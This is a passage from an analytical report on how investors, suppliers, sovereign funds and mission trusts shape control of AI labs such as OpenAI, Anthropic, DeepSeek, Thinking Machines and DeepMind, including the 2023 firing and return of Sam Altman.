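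Murati's 2025 deal went further than supervoting shares. She would have one more board vote than all the other directors combined, according to documents for potential investors that The Information described. With four other directors, she would have five of the nine votes. The Information later explained that the arrangement covers decisions such as accepting a takeover offer, firing executives and setting their pay.

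*The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) noted that the founding team would also get shares with 100 votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the team has a majority of shareholder votes with just under 1% of the equity. The board vote matters too, because a founder can win every shareholder vote and still be in a minority on the board. Investors usually get their seats by contract, and more of them join the board with each round.

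Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, led the round on these terms. Don Butler, an investor at Thomvest Ventures, told Garfinkle that investors might accept them because a company like Microsoft would probably pay a billion dollars or two just to hire Murati's team, and preferred stock would return the investors' money first. They could expect to get their capital back in a bad case and own part of the next Google in a good one. On this reasoning, preferred stock partly replaces control as protection for investors.

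Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures expected few investors to copy Mira Murati's deal at Thinking Machines, because it leaves the other directors no real role in decisions such as when to sell. Murati doesn't seem to have needed her extra vote to block a sale so far. She reportedly rejected a $1 billion offer from Meta in mid-2025, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026), but investors valued the company at $12 billion that summer and had no reason to want the sale. In the same interview, Murati said of OpenAI that governance "should not hinge on one person", although governance at Thinking Machines largely depends on her.

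The lab's next round was a better test of what that control is worth. In late 2025 Thinking Machines was seeking a valuation of $50 billion or more. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that several founding members then left for OpenAI, and the talks failed. By September 2026 the lab was discussing raising $5–6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, and the chip maker Nvidia would supply about half, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026). In November it was still preparing the round, and about a third of its team had left, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (2026).

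So far investors have changed the price and timing of the lab's fundraising but left Murati in control. Raising $5 billion at a $40 billion pre-money valuation sells 11.1% of the company, while raising it at $50 billion sells 9.1%. The lower price would reduce existing shareholders' stake by only two more percentage points, but the lab has waited about a year for money it needs for computing. Murati still had the deciding vote in September. New investors can ask for more ordinary terms, and Garfinkle expected them to if a company's results disappointed, but nobody has reported such a demand here.

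### OpenAI: money that depended on a new structure

From 2019, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The company's directors had to put its mission ahead of investors' interests.

In October 2024, a group including Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a post-money valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company with no cap on investors' returns within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit would own shares but no longer run the business. OpenAI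 said that investors, at this scale of funding, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

SoftBank then made it more costly for OpenAI to fail to restructure. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a $40 billion round at a post-money valuation of $300 billion. About $10 billion would arrive in April and the rest around the end of the year, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by December 31. Kaplan and Stromberg found the same kind of staged financing in ordinary venture contracts, but here half of the largest private round up to that time depended on a legal change.

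OpenAI met the deadline with a different structure from the one it had proposed. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring closed in October. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their value, in a company that could eventually go public. But the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, with about 26% of the equity and the power to appoint the commercial company's directors. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its commitment in December 2025, which took its stake to about 11%.

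The investors insisted on the part of the plan that affected their returns and accepted a compromise over who chose the board. They also had good reason to pay, because OpenAI's value had risen since they promised the money, which weakened any threat to withhold it. In October 2025 OpenAI's employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion, so if SoftBank had withheld its money, it would have given up the right to buy at a much lower price.

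Altman also wanted the restructuring, since it would make raising money easier, so investors were not forcing him to change course. The deadline put pressure mainly on the nonprofit's directors and the two attorneys general, who had to weigh their objections against the possible loss of $20 billion. Investors' conditions can therefore strengthen a founder against the people who are supposed to supervise the company.

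### Sovereign wealth funds and Amodei's memo

Few private investors can fill rounds of tens of billions of dollars, but sovereign wealth funds, which are government-owned investment funds, can. Many of the largest belong to the oil and gas states of the Persian Gulf. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that specialises in AI, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The foreign governments that own such funds may want data centres, chips or technology as well as a financial return.

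Anthropic changed its position on investment from the Gulf. In 2024 it reportedly ruled out Saudi Arabia, on national security grounds, as a buyer for the Anthropic stake that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. In July 2025 Amodei told staff in an internal message, which *Wired* published, that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside", but argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

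In the memo, Amodei distinguished between taking the Gulf states' money and building large training clusters on their territory, which would give those governments physical control of the hardware. Anthropic would accept purely financial investment. Amodei recognized that a fund that might invest again has some soft power even if its contract gives it none, and that the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions. Anthropic planned to find out how much it could raise without them and to hold firm if the funds asked for more.

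Amodei answered the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that a company can consistently want a rule that nobody takes this money and still reluctantly take it when everyone else does. That argument would justify copying almost anything a rival does first. But it does show that Anthropic changed its policy because of its rivals. No Gulf fund had to press Amodei, because OpenAI and xAI were already raising money in the Gulf.

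Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and MGX co-led the company's $30 billion round in February 2026. No reports have shown that either fund gained a say over Anthropic's models or policies, although private investment contracts aren't fully public. Anthropic's listing should reduce whatever informal influence the funds had, because the company can now raise money from the public.

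### DeepSeek: outside money without votes

Liang Wenfeng went longest without outside investors, paying for DeepSeek from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and his own wealth until 2026. But in May 2026 he told prospective investors that the company could lose momentum without the money to keep its best people and expand its computing, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek拟明年第二季度在上海上市，梁文锋开启新融资* (2026). Rivals had already hired several of its researchers. Options also help keep staff, and CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* argues that DeepSeek needed a funding round to put a value on its options.

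DeepSeek's valuation rose quickly, to Liang's advantage. In April there was talk of the company raising at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of that, Jiang reported.

The other investors got very few rights. They had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages, so they don't hold DeepSeek's shares directly. They have no votes and can't sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The one exception was China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which bought shares in DeepSeek itself, with votes and no lock-up. It paid only about $150 million, according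 to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. That is roughly a quarter of one percent of the company. Tencent reportedly invested about ten times as much and got no vote. The state fund can't outvote Liang, and the Chinese government has stronger ways to influence a company than a stake of that size.

A second round ran from July to October 2026 and raised $15 billion, nearly double the initial target, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. DeepSeek vetted investors closely and reportedly rejected private funds that had raised their money from individuals, according to Mint's *DeepSeek doubles funding target to $15 billion ahead of 2027 IPO*. It also took a risk that a founder short of money could hardly have taken. It suspended the deal for a while after comments widely attributed to Liang spread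 on social media, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*.

Fundraising still dilutes Liang's stake. CIW puts his position before the first round at about 84%. If that figure measures ownership, he held about 79% after the first round, in which the company sold a 12.5% stake, of which Liang bought 5 percentage points. The company sold roughly another 17% in the second round, which reduced his stake to about 66% if he bought none of it. That matches the two-thirds he reportedly owns now. Two more rounds the size of the second would take him below half if he didn't invest, although he would keep most of the votes through the partnership.

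Liang used this position to promise investors that he would put the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities) ahead of profit, and that DeepSeek would keep publishing open models. Most investors would resist such a promise, but these investors accepted it. Liang can set these terms only while more investors want to take part than he has room for. DeepSeek's circumstances will change if it lists in Shanghai early in 2027, as it plans to do. It must first restructure and get approval from Chinese regulators.

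### DeepMind: founders who sold the whole company

Founders who sell their company no longer have to raise money, because the buyer funds it. Broughman and Fried note that a sale, unlike a stock market listing, never returns control to the founder, who can only work for the new owner as a hired manager.

Hassabis and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. They negotiated conditions that barred Google from using DeepMind's technology for military purposes and required it to set up an ethics board to oversee the work. Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board constrained anything.

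DeepMind had a lot of freedom in practice. It stayed in London, chose long research projects and did not have to earn much from outside customers. It lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 Alphabet cancelled about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Few independent startups could have found investors that patient.

But the founders wanted a legal right to this independence. They argued that no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build, and for several years they negotiated with Google over a separate legal structure, including a form that nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that May. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because Google owned its shares, paid its bills and could block the sale of a stake to anyone else. The founders could threaten to quit, but they would have had to leave the laboratory's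 models, data and computers behind.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. He gained a bigger job and more computing power, but the unit now had to produce Google's main commercial models. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new policy.

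## Cloud and chip companies that are both investors and suppliers

DeepMind's founders sold their whole company to a technology giant. Founders who don't want to do that can sell a giant a minority stake and rent its computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The buyer is then a strategic investor, a company that buys a stake partly for business reasons, usually because it also sells to the firm or distributes its products. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing capacity over the internet (cloud computing), while Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD design chips. All six now own shares in Anthropic.

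### How the money goes round

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. That is six times the most Microsoft agreed to invest. Azure runs largely on Nvidia's chips, so some of that money will go to Nvidia. If Anthropic uses the computing to build better models and wins more customers, the investors' shares also gain value.

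This loop makes a stake cheaper for a supplier than for anyone else. Suppose a supplier invests I, the AI company spends a fraction s of it with the supplier, and the supplier keeps a fraction m of each sale after the cost of providing it. The stake really costs the supplier

C = I × (1 − s × m)

Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends 80% of it on the supplier's products. If the supplier keeps 60% of each sale as profit, it gets back $4.8 billion, so its stake costs $5.2 billion. A pension fund would pay the full $10 billion for the same stake. However, the supplier gets this discount only if it could not have sold the same capacity to someone else. Chips are scarce now, so the stake probably costs the supplier closer to $10 billion, and its main gain is a large customer for years ahead.

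The stakes have also risen in value. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic from 2023 and valued its holding at roughly $74 billion in an April 2026 filing. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on it in one quarter. The same ties would also spread losses. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* describes the International Monetary Fund's fear of a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, in which suppliers' shares would fall, their debts would become harder to repay, and they would lose the sales they were counting on.

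### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. It also got a licence to OpenAI's technology, but the licence did not cover artificial general intelligence, which the contract defined as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI's directors decided whether the company had built such a system, so Microsoft could have lost its rights through a decision on which it had no vote.

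Microsoft had leverage in 2025 because OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and risked losing up to $20 billion from SoftBank if it didn't do so by the December deadline. OpenAI (2025) published the terms that October. Microsoft got a stake of about 27%, worth $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after artificial general intelligence (AGI). An independent panel would check any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business.

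Amazon then gave OpenAI an alternative. It planned to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI also wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which threatened Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft considered suing but didn't. In April 2026 the two companies changed their contract again, and OpenAI (2026) set out the main terms:

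- **Exclusivity.** OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, but they normally come out on Azure first.
- **Rights to models.** Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can license the same technology to others.
- **Revenue share.** OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) puts it at 20%, including sales on rival clouds. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales.
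- **Artificial general intelligence.** The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, and the clause that could have cut Microsoft off is gone.

Particle's *OpenAIMicrosoft Deal Caps Revenue Share at $38 Billion, Shifts to Non-Exclusive Licensing* reports a $38 billion cap on the revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft. With revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would pay $10 billion a year and reach the cap in just under four years, close to the end of the deal, so the cap saves it money only if revenue grows. If revenue doubled, OpenAI would reach the cap in less than two years.

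A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Microsoft also had a lot to lose from a fight with OpenAI. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total, came from OpenAI, and that OpenAI still owed it $7.2 billion for earlier transactions when the quarter ended. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes a similar dependence in its AI revenue. In Emerson's terms, each company has power over the other, and Microsoft's advantage shrank once Amazon offered OpenAI money and chips. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had also fallen to 24% in September.

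### Amazon, Google and Nvidia at Anthropic

Anthropic has never given one cloud company the exclusive position that Microsoft had at OpenAI. In April 2026 it made large deals with both Amazon and Google.

According to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, Amazon invested another $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more if the companies reached agreed milestones, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud and chips over ten years. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, some of Amazon's financing is a credit line that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon delivers computing capacity and that expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing.

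Nolan reported that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. Shortly before the listing, Anthropic could still request $20 billion from Google if it met certain conditions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Google then bought about $10 billion of shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing, and the conditional amount fell to $10 billion. The purchase therefore mostly replaced conditional funding with cash.

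After the listing, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026). Amazon would own nearly 24% if it had converted all its notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. A contract limits Google to 15%. Neither company can outvote the founders with its stake, because business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary votes.

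The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models of their own, but Nvidia earns money mainly by selling chips to whoever is building models. It loses most when a large buyer moves to other chips, as Anthropic partly has. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reported that Nvidia bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in instalments as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In February 2026 it agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead.

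Anthropic's main supplier contracts are much larger than the suppliers' investments in the company. The amounts below come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026), and the exit terms from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Supplier | What Anthropic buys | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can leave early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
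| Broadcom | Leases on Google-designed chips | $161.2 billion | After five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | Cloud computing | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | Computing on Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, partly on Trainium | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
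| Microsoft | Cloud computing on Nvidia chips | At least $47.2 billion | May 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

### How long Anthropic could keep paying

A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing capacity over several years, and the buyer must often pay even if its revenue falls short. In September, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, and about 80% of that either could not be canceled or was payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic uses less of Google's cloud than it promised, it must pay Google the difference. But about 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 depended on how much customers used, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so its sales can fall much faster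 than its costs.

By November 10 Anthropic's total commitments had risen from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, and the part due within twelve months from $69.8 billion to $70.7 billion. About $451.6 billion of the total is due by the end of 2030. Of that, $380.9 billion is due in the 39 months after the first year, or about $117 billion a year. Tom's Hardware calculated $103 billion a year from the five contracts with the largest stated amounts.

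The banks used their option to sell extra shares, so the listing and the private sale together brought in about $117 billion after fees, more than the first announcements suggested. With the $131.8 billion Anthropic already held, that makes about $249 billion, not counting what the company has earned or spent since September.

Suppose revenue stopped growing:

1. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, which is $67.8 billion a year.
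2. Total costs that quarter were about $17.5 billion. Computing took 58% of revenue, or $9.8 billion, and $2 billion was a charge for matching employees' donations that used no cash. The other $5.7 billion went on staff, partners' fees and everything else, which is $22.8 billion a year.
3. Anthropic would then have $45 billion a year left for computing.
4. In the first year it would owe $70.7 billion and take $25.7 billion from its savings.
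5. From October 2027 it would owe about $117 billion a year and need about $72 billion a year from its savings.

| Revenue | Left for computing each year | Savings last until, without the listing | Savings last until, with the listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at the third-quarter level | $45 billion | March 2029 | November 2030 |
| Falls by half | $11 billion | June 2028 | July 2029 |

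The listing gave Anthropic about a year and a half more if revenue stays flat. To pay without using savings, it would need around $140 billion a year in revenue, just over twice what it makes now. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and two more quarters of that growth would be enough if other costs stayed the same. Other costs would probably rise, though, because cloud companies take a cut when they resell Claude.

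The estimate could be too high or too low. About $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions or can end early, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Cancelling the SpaceX contract alone would save about $37 billion a year, half of the yearly shortfall after 2027, although Anthropic would also lose whatever revenue that capacity earned. But the total leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

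Anthropic can also borrow from Broadcom, one of its suppliers, by issuing it up to $42 billion of convertible notes to help pay its rent, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). The interest rate is normally 9%. If Anthropic misses the revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. At that discount, Broadcom would get about $11.8 billion of shares for every $10 billion of debt it converted. This financing therefore becomes more expensive when Anthropic is most likely to need it.

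In October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic, must cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion. Broadcom too therefore has good reason to renegotiate rather than push Anthropic into default.

### What a supplier without votes can change

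Suppliers most clearly influence which chips a company uses. Google and AMD link part of their funding for Anthropic to their own equipment, and Amazon's credit line becomes available as Amazon delivers capacity. OpenAI agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips in the same deal that promised it money from Amazon. Anthropic told investors that raising money from the public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding, which implies that its suppliers' money had limited that choice.

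Shortages of computing capacity make this influence stronger. Tom's Hardware reports that demand for Anthropic's services has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of computing on short contracts, at much higher prices than in its long-term deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as a main reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in one quarter. A cloud company with its own models must also decide whether scarce chips should go to those models or to a customer that competes with them. Anthropic warned of this in its prospectus, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and said that cloud companies could also favour their own models in price and placement. But companies list nearly every possible risk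 in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that any cloud company has done these things.

Suppliers also distribute the models. Amazon sells Claude to its cloud customers, and Microsoft offers it in Copilot, its AI assistant. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, it included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. They had a strong claim on security grounds, because so much of the world's software runs on their products, and Anthropic also included organisations with no stake in the company, such as the Linux Foundation. The suppliers' inclusion could therefore reflect their influence, but it doesn't prove it.

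A supplier can even affect who runs the company. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and learned only minutes beforehand that the directors were dismissing Altman. Within three days Nadella had offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, which made the staff's threat to leave much more credible. Altman soon returned as chief executive. Microsoft's leverage as a supplier had protected the founder from the board that formally controlled the company.

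The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had better access to these contracts than most outsiders because it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information. Its staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) that the cloud companies had gained shares in the AI companies and, in some cases, part of their revenue. They had also gained varying rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to limit deals with rivals. The AI companies had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies could see sensitive technical and business information that others could not.

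The report warned that these terms could make it harder to switch suppliers and could restrict other companies' access to computing and talent. It did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. It predates the 2025 and 2026 changes to Microsoft's contract, which removed the strongest exclusive rights, so it describes the investors' position at about its peak.

Anthropic has worked to reduce its suppliers' power over it. It uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software that spreads work across them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). It is also leasing equipment directly and placing it in data centres run by outside partners, so that it depends less on cloud companies that compete with it. These steps give Anthropic real alternatives, but a five-year lease on one type of chip is expensive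 to abandon even if the software could run elsewhere.

Long contracts also limit what the suppliers can do. Broadcom can't cancel its leases unless there is a default. In return, Anthropic has promised to pay for years, and it would still owe the money if a founder wanted to slow down.

Suppliers would also damage their own investments by withholding chips from an AI company. At Anthropic's listing price, its issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, and Amazon's 14.6% stake was worth about $160 billion. Amazon also expects at least $110 billion of orders from Anthropic by 2036. Nobody has reported a case in which Amazon, Google or Nvidia stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from releasing a model or made either change a safety policy. Quiet pressure would be hard to detect, but an investor with this much at stake would need a strong reason to make threats.

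### Renting from a rival

SpaceX also supplies Anthropic, but it has no reported stake in the company and competes with it through xAI. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total, for capacity at its Colossus data centres. By October the companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity.

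Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Musk could then take back the capacity while Anthropic was training a model on it, for example if xAI needed it for its own models. Anthropic would have three months to find a replacement while chips are scarce.

However, SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year in rent, more than twice what Fortune calculated it would have left from its listing for AI infrastructure. The short notice period also benefits Anthropic, because the SpaceX contract would be the easiest of its large commitments to end if its revenue stalled. Its payments to Google, Amazon and Broadcom would continue.

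## Trusts, foundations and public-benefit charters above the founders

Cloud companies and investors can put pressure on a founder by withholding chips or money. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each put a mission guardian above their founders. This is a body that investors don't choose and that can put the company's mission above their wishes. OpenAI's guardian is a nonprofit foundation and Anthropic's is a trust. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, but that legal form does less by itself than its name suggests.

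### What a public benefit corporation requires

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company run it for its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

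Delaware law doesn't say how much weight directors must give each interest. They meet the duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and choose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. A court would probably accept a board's decision to hold back a profitable model because it is dangerous, or to release the same model because the revenue would pay for safety research.

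Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance profit against the company's public purpose. In a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so $2 million of Anthropic stock is enough. But few investors would pay for a lawsuit to make their own company earn less. People harmed by a model could sue for the harm, but they couldn't use this law to argue that the directors had neglected humanity's interests. The company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose.

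The public-benefit form mostly protects directors who already want to give up some profit. For example, shareholders would have a weak case against the directors for losing military sales in the dispute with the Pentagon. But a board that put profit first would also face little legal risk. It matters more who picks the directors and whether they can enforce their decisions.

### The firing and return of Sam Altman

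OpenAI's directors tried to remove Sam Altman permanently as chief executive in November 2023. They governed the nonprofit that then controlled the company and chose their own successors, while Microsoft and the other investors had no votes. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Altman had helped design this structure, under which the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

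The board had six members. Altman, chairman Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever ran the company. The outsiders were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the Georgetown University policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Three other directors had left earlier that year and the rest hadn't agreed on replacements, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

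Sutskever gave the three outsiders a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of playing executives off against each other. Sutskever later testified that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The outsiders had complaints of their own. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

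On Friday, November 17, the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening.

Investors began pressing for Altman's return the next day. Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. The investors didn't have the votes to overrule the board, so they lobbied the directors and Microsoft. Meanwhile, the directors asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, but he declined.

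Talks over Altman's return broke down on Sunday. The directors hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Within hours, Nadella offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new research group at Microsoft.

On Monday most of the staff signed a letter telling the directors to resign, and about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft (Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*). Murati and Sutskever also signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted taking part in the firing.

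Late on November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. As concessions to the directors, Altman had to give up a board seat for the time being and accept an independent investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

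The investigators reported in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, had caused Altman's firing, and he rejoined the board. Fried and Reiter believe safety was at least part of the reason. The two accounts overlap, because directors can't supervise safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about it.

The directors had all the formal control, and no court reversed their decision. They lost because OpenAI was worth very little without its staff, who could have moved to Microsoft and continued much of the same work with its licence and computers. Employees also had money at stake, since the share sale depended on the company surviving.

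The order of events suggests the staff and Microsoft mattered more than the financial investors. The investors had been pushing for Altman's return since Saturday, yet on Sunday the directors still chose Shear. The directors gave way only after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. But it's hard to separate these groups completely, because the investors were also buying the employees' shares.

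The directors weakened their position by giving the staff no reason to accept the loss of a popular leader and by surprising the one partner that could hire everybody. A board that had explained itself and lined up a permanent successor might have kept more people. So the episode is good evidence that the right to dismiss a founder isn't enough by itself, but weaker evidence that a guardian will always lose.

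### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of the company after the October 2025 restructuring, has a special class of shares that lets it appoint the company's directors and remove any of them.

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation is supposed to hold back a profitable model if it is dangerous, but it gets much richer if the company does well. Its directors must spend the money on charitable work rather than keep it, but the more good they expect to do with it, the more harmful a delay seems.

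California and Delaware had a say in the restructuring because state attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. Either state could have sued to stop the restructuring, and a lawsuit could have lasted past SoftBank's deadline. The attorneys general used this leverage to get OpenAI to accept their terms in exchange for a promise not to object.

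Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes the memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. The memorandum confirms the Foundation's power over the directors and lets the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation rather than the company, require changes to safety procedures. The committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

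The terms also change the duties of the company's directors. According to Fried and Reiter, directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security, and may put the mission above profit on other matters. This goes further than an ordinary public benefit corporation, where directors have to weigh profit against the mission. The Foundation can also veto major transactions.

For an ordinary release, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model. That decision stands unless the committee steps in, and for that to happen a member has to notice a problem and act, relying mostly on information that the company has produced.

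The committee's independence depends on a few people. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Otherwise the two boards have nearly the same members. Fried and Reiter found that the Foundation had appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, so most of the Foundation's directors are supervising themselves.

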